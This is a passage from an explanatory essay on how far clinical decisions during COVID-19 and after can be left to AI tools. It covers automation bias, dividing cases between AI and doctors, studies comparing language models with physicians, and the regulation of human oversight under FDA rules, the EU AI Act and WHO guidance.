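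Marking the area gained 7.5 points when the advice was good and lost 2.5 when it was bad, so it helps on balance if the tool is right more than a quarter of the time. But neither kind of explanation did much to protect doctors from wrong advice.

Citations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In the dermatology study, doctors judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When the answer was wrong and no source seemed to support it, doctors who had started out right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the doctors were not assigned to see good or bad citations. Doctors already inclined to change their minds may also have been more likely to see support in the sources.

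Another common proposal is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Chanda and colleagues did this, and doctors still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Everett and colleagues found that AI helped whether people saw its answer before or after giving their own. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports no significant difference in trust between clinicians who saw the AI first and those who gave their own view first, though the groups were very small. Worryingly, the AI made these clinicians more confident without making them significantly more accurate. Recording the first answer is still worthwhile, because without it a hospital can't count how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

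Agarwal and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by dividing the cases. They estimate that most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Suppose the AI is very confident about 600 of the 1,000 scans in the earlier example and gets 98% of them right, but only 78% of the other 400, for the same total of 900. If the radiologist reads only those 400 and gets her usual 80% right, the total rises to 588 + 320 = 908, and she has 600 fewer scans to read. If she also has the clinical history and gets 85% right, the total is 928.

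This arrangement depends on the AI being right when it is confident. The early X-ray models that relied on side markers could be confident and wrong, and a rule that accepted confident readings without review would have missed those errors. A hospital could guard against that by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans left to the AI, much as Eva kept testing some travellers who looked safe. The sample would have to be large enough to reveal a problem within days, and the radiologists would have to read it without seeing the AI's answer.

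## The argument for leaving the decision with people

If a hospital lets software handle the confident cases alone, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, no radiologist looks at most of its scans. Many doctors and health agencies would reject that on principle. In its 2021 guidance on AI in health, the World Health Organization wrote that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Role of AI in COVID response increasingly questioned*). This falls under the first of the guidance's six principles, protecting human autonomy. In May 2026, WHPA (2026), an alliance of international associations of doctors, nurses and other health professions, asked regulators to make sure that licensed professionals "retain final clinical authority".

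The argument for leaving the decision with people has four premises: a model has only its data to work from, a new disease makes old data a less reliable guide to new patients, serious choices involve values, and someone has to be accountable for the result. Evidence that a model is accurate can weaken the first two premises, but values and responsibility would still matter if every prediction were perfect.

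### What the data leave out

American researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the others. Oderkirk's *Artificial intelligence in health still needs human intelligence* explains that the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more aggressive treatment kept more of them alive.

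Suppose that pneumonia patients with asthma have a 20% risk of death on an ordinary ward and 6% in intensive care, while other pneumonia patients have an 11% risk on the ward. Because the hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, its records show a death rate of 6% for them and 11% for everyone else. The model's predictions are correct as long as the hospital keeps this policy. But if staff start using the score to decide who needs intensive care, they will put the asthma patients on the ward, and 14 more in every 100 of them will die. More records from the same hospital would not help, because none would be of an asthma patient treated on the ward.

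The researchers caught the error because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and because their method let them see what was driving the predictions. Supporters of human control think doctors have a lot of this kind of knowledge. "Clinical judgement is not just data processing", one clinician says in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study. It also draws on how patients look when they speak and on what they leave out.

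Cave, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) argue in *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* that a program pursues the goal its designers gave it and takes no account of any harm they left out. Some tools for prioritising hospital resources predicted death from COVID-19 but not long COVID, the lasting illness that follows some infections. If the people at risk of long COVID are not the ones at risk of dying, a hospital that relies only on such a tool could increase the total harm.

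All this is true, but it doesn't show that the doctor predicts better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as which students would succeed and which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared the two across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, even though the experts often had more information. The experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of counting.

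One explanation is that people apply their own knowledge inconsistently. Suppose researchers fit a formula to a doctor's past estimates, so that it reproduces her usual way of weighing the facts. Her accuracy then has two parts:

her accuracy = f × c + d × √(1 − c²)

Each letter is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The letter f measures how well the formula tracks what happens to patients, c how closely her estimates follow the formula, and d how well her departures from it track what happens. If f is 0.6, c is 0.8 and her departures are random, making d 0, her accuracy is 0.48. A formula copied from her own habits would be more accurate, at 0.6. With the same f and c, she does better than the formula only if d is above 0.2, so her departures have to contain real information about the patient.

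People sometimes know something relevant that the model does not. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did better when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. But in Oxford, the CURIAL model and the first doctor to see each patient were equally good at clearing people who did not have COVID-19, even though the doctor could see and talk to the patient.

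Doctors don't always expect much from the software. *Clinical Utility and Functionality of an Artificial Intelligence–Based App to Predict Mortality*, a 2021 study of COVID-19 care, reports hospital doctors' views on an app that estimated the risk of death. One said that in practice it was "quite obvious" which patients would deteriorate. Several said the app would reassure them when it agreed with them, and most would look at the patient again when it strongly disagreed. A second look is sensible, because a strong disagreement may mean that the doctor or the app has missed something. The reassurance is less useful, because the doctor and the app rely on much of the same information.

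So the premise holds in a limited form. A doctor has good reason to overrule a model when she knows a specific fact that the model lacks and that clearly affects the outcome. A general feeling that the patient is different is a much weaker reason.

### When the disease is new

The WHO's 2021 guidance notes that data "are initially scarce for a new disease such as COVID-19", and Oderkirk adds that in a pandemic the data may not exist at all. Cave and colleagues warn that people who quickly build a system for a virus they barely understand are likely to rely on simplified assumptions and on datasets that miss many real cases. The failures of the early prognostic models, described above, support this warning.

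Doctors, however, lacked experience for the same reason. Early in 2020 the WHO advised against routinely giving steroids to patients with COVID-19, largely because of experience with other viral lung infections. RECOVERY, a large British trial, then assigned 2,104 hospital patients to dexamethasone, a steroid, and 4,321 to usual care. Results released in June showed that among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of the others. For these patients, the sickest in the trial, the experts' inference from other diseases had been wrong.

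A model trained on hospital records from early 2020 would probably not have discovered whether steroids improved survival. Few patients had received them, and doctors had chosen those patients for reasons that also affected their survival, so it took an experiment to settle the question.

A model can be useful even when there is little data on the new disease. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model when individual-level data are not available* (2020), by Barda, Riesel and colleagues, describes how Clalit, Israel's largest health provider, built one before it had any COVID-19 records to learn from. The team trained a model on earlier cases of severe respiratory infection to rank people by risk, then adjusted the risks to match the death rates that other countries had published for COVID-19. When Clalit's own patients began to fall ill with COVID-19, the model had an AUROC of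 0.943. At a threshold of 5%, it flagged 15% of patients, including 88% of those who died. Oderkirk reports that Clalit texted people at high risk to warn them.

That AUROC looks better than the figures for hospital models partly because the group included people of all ages, and age alone separates a healthy 25-year-old from a frail 85-year-old. The COVID-19 Vulnerability Index, which also used data from older lung infections, failed badly when tested abroad. But the Israeli result shows that old data can be useful when people correct them with the few new facts available.

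At the start of an epidemic, people can adapt faster than a fitted formula. A doctor can change what she does after a phone call from a colleague in a city that the virus reached a week earlier, while the formula stays the same until somebody refits it. Michigan's nurses noticed that the sepsis alerts had changed before any analyst did. This advantage shrinks as records build up, though it can return with a new variant. Britain had enough records to build the ISARIC 4C models within about a year.

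This premise is therefore true for a period, and while it holds, it counts against confident predictions from experts as well as from models. It is a good reason to distrust a tool built in March 2020, but on its own it is not a reason to prefer a doctor's judgement from the same month.

### Values in the rule and values in the patient

Cave and colleagues use Britain's contact-tracing app to illustrate the role of values. Leading health officials wanted the app to send its data to a central store, where machine learning might help predict the spread of the disease. Legal and security experts wanted the data to stay on people's phones to protect privacy. The UK eventually chose the second design. A more accurate model could not have settled the dispute, because it was about how much privacy a given gain in prediction was worth. Cave and colleagues call such decisions "inherently value laden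 choices, about which reasonable people might disagree".

People can choose values beforehand, as they did for the ventilator plans, and write them into a public rule for software to apply. This works for values that a whole society has to settle, such as whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, but less well for the values of an individual patient. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* gives the example of a hospital patient with a sizeable mass in the upper part of the lung. Doctors may know that such a mass has a high chance of spreading and still not know whether to take a sample now or order more scans first. That depends on whether the patient will accept an invasive procedure and whether she tends to miss follow-up visits.

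The right threshold for an alarm also depends on the patient's wishes, because an unnecessary move to intensive care does more harm to someone who dreads it than to someone who would try any treatment. Those wishes are not in any training data until someone asks the patient about them.

The premise still holds, but it doesn't give the doctor's own values any special authority. Public bodies should choose the values used to decide between patients, and patients should supply the values used to decide their own treatment. Software could ask a patient about her values and apply her answers, but a frightened person with a fever may not give considered answers to a questionnaire, and a good doctor would notice that.

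Cave and colleagues place the final decision earlier than the bedside, with the politicians and public health officials who decide whether to deploy an AI system. They say these officials are responsible for the system's ethics and should consult the people it will affect. A government that did this well could satisfy their concern about values and still let the software decide individual cases, much as Greece did at its border.

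### Stronger models against doctors

Most of the pandemic's AI tools were narrow programs trained on data from a few hundred or a few thousand patients. Newer language models have been trained on a large share of what people have written about medicine, including the fact that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared these models directly with doctors.

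Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, published the best known study in *Science* in April 2026. They tested a reasoning model from OpenAI on published case reports, written cases and the records of real emergency patients. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the emergency test. The researchers picked patients at random and asked for a diagnosis at three points: triage on arrival, the first doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

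Reviewers graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 51 of 76 cases (67.1%), compared with 38 (50.0%) and 42 (55.3%) for the two doctors. The nine-case gap between the model and the better doctor could partly be luck, but the model did at least as well as both doctors at the later stages too. Its lead was largest at triage, where staff knew least about the patient.

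KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medicine was failing, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body and can inflame the heart. The article also reports the researchers' reservations. The model worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought it would have been less impressive on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Raj Manrai, another researcher, said that nobody on the team thought the findings supported replacing doctors.

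Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. The doctors were also giving second opinions, so the test removed whatever advantage they gain from examining people. It was a fair test of reasoning from a record, but it is a poor guide to how the model would compare with a doctor at the bedside.

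In October 2026, a Microsoft system that works through cases in steps produced an even larger gap. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It diagnosed 83% of them, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the tests it chose also had lower estimated costs. These results all came from a simulation, and generalists may be the wrong comparison, since in practice they would refer many patients this puzzling to a specialist.

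These results seriously weaken the claim that a doctor has better information than the model. Much of a doctor's background knowledge is now in the model's training data, and the model can combine it with messy hospital records. The model still lacks whatever nobody has written down, such as the patient's appearance, a smell, or a relative's comment that the patient isn't usually this confused.

The studies provide almost no evidence on the premise about new diseases. Their cases involved diseases that medicine had already described, so reviewers could mark the answers. In January 2020, no textbook described the disease that was spreading in Wuhan. A direct test would give the records of the first COVID-19 patients to a model whose training text ended before December 2019, and check whether it reported an unfamiliar illness or confidently diagnosed flu. There seems to be no published test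 of this kind. A current model might cope better than the tools of 2020, because it can read a new report from another hospital on the day it appears, as a doctor can.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI or doctors are better at choosing treatment, a decision that involves values. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. But a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues tested decisions about what to do next in five written cases, and according to Cohen, a chatbot working alone did better than 46 doctors who had only internet search and medical references. Brodeur and colleagues' model led doctors by 55 percentage points on similar cases, though allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap is not clean evidence that the model is better.

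Part of the disagreement is about what such tests measure. A written case already includes the patient's preferences, and experts have decided in advance which answers earn marks. A model can score highly by choosing what those experts would choose, without finding out what a real patient wants or whether she has understood the options.

### Answering for the result

Comparing accuracy cannot establish who should answer for a mistake. If a doctor sends home a man who then dies, his family can ask her why, a court can examine her reasons, and her employer or professional regulator can act. Cave and colleagues ask who is accountable when a system automates that decision, and how the people affected can learn which values guide it. They see the same difficulty when the system only makes a recommendation, because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice.

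Requiring a person to sign off on the output does not solve this. A radiologist who has to approve 200 software readings in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. If she can't tell why the software reached its answer, and her employer expects her to keep up, she has very little control over the result but still takes the blame when a reading is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

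Despite the objection, the premise holds if it means that somebody with real control must answer for the decision. That person needs to know how the tool performed in tests on similar patients, and needs the time to check its advice and the authority to reject it. If no member of staff meets these conditions, responsibility belongs with the hospital managers who bought the tool, the company that sold it or the official who approved it. This reading permits some automatic decisions. Greek officials could answer for Eva because they had set its limits and met its designers twice a week, although they did not choose which individual travellers were selected for testing.

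During the pandemic, many hospitals did not meet even this standard. Besides the nondisclosure agreements mentioned earlier, hospitals sometimes said they were using a tool only for research, which made it hard to learn how much doctors relied on it. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that she had asked one company selling deep-learning software to explain its approach and not heard back. She later found several published models by researchers tied to the company, all at high risk of bias. She said, "We don't actually know what the company implemented."

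A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its code and prices private. But if a hospital can't name its software or publish the test results, it is nearly impossible for an injured patient to show what went wrong or for another hospital to learn from it.

Regulators also relaxed their checks. In April 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that during the emergency it would not object if makers modified certain imaging systems it had already cleared, including image-analysis software, without the usual advance submission, as long as the change did not create an undue risk. The FDA could also issue emergency use authorisations for new products when it was reasonable to believe that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, which is a lower bar than ordinary approval. In September 2020 it issued one for COViage, Dascena's software for predicting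 which COVID-19 inpatients would develop breathing failure or unstable circulation.

Lowering the standard of review was defensible when a full review might have outlasted the first wave. But it moved much of the checking from the regulator to the hospitals when their staff had the least time to do it, and some hospitals had signed contracts that stopped them from comparing findings with each other.

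### What the law requires of human oversight

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support tools from FDA regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a tool must, among other conditions, let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can check the reasons will do so, which experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt.

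The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for what it calls high-risk systems. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system. Hospitals, as users or "deployers", must inform staff about the oversight requirements, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

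Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in June the Council of the EU announced final approval of a delay (*Artificial Intelligence*). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The amendments were in force by the end of July, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most diagnostic and decision support software counts as a medical device and so gets the later date, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing, in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so a triage tool that is not a medical device would come under the rules eight months earlier.

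The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. The European Commission can limit requirements that overlap with medical device law. In December 2025 it proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. For now, EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have serious effects on them. A hospital can often avoid that rule by having somebody confirm each decision, though the confirmation has to be more than a formality.

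In November 2025 the WHO's European office reported that only 8% of countries in its region had liability standards for AI in health, which determine who is responsible if a system makes an error or causes harm. Among the region's countries, 86% called legal uncertainty the main barrier to adopting AI.

The WHO's guidance is not binding, and it has kept to its 2021 position as the models have improved. Its 2025 guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images, again calls for appropriate human oversight, according to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*. A central principle of a WHO discussion paper from June 2026 is that AI should augment human judgement, not automate it, according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*. The paper also calls for steps that cannot go ahead without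 a person's approval, and for oversight panels that include experts in methods and ethics. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), published in July, deals with the ethics committees that review AI studies. Slow approvals by committees of this kind held up research in 2020.

A future emergency could suspend much of this. EU medical device law lets a national authority allow a product that has not completed its assessment if public health requires it, and the AI Act contains a similar exception for stand-alone systems. Under either exception, a hospital would still have to put a competent person in charge of the tool, and it would have to find that person during a surge.
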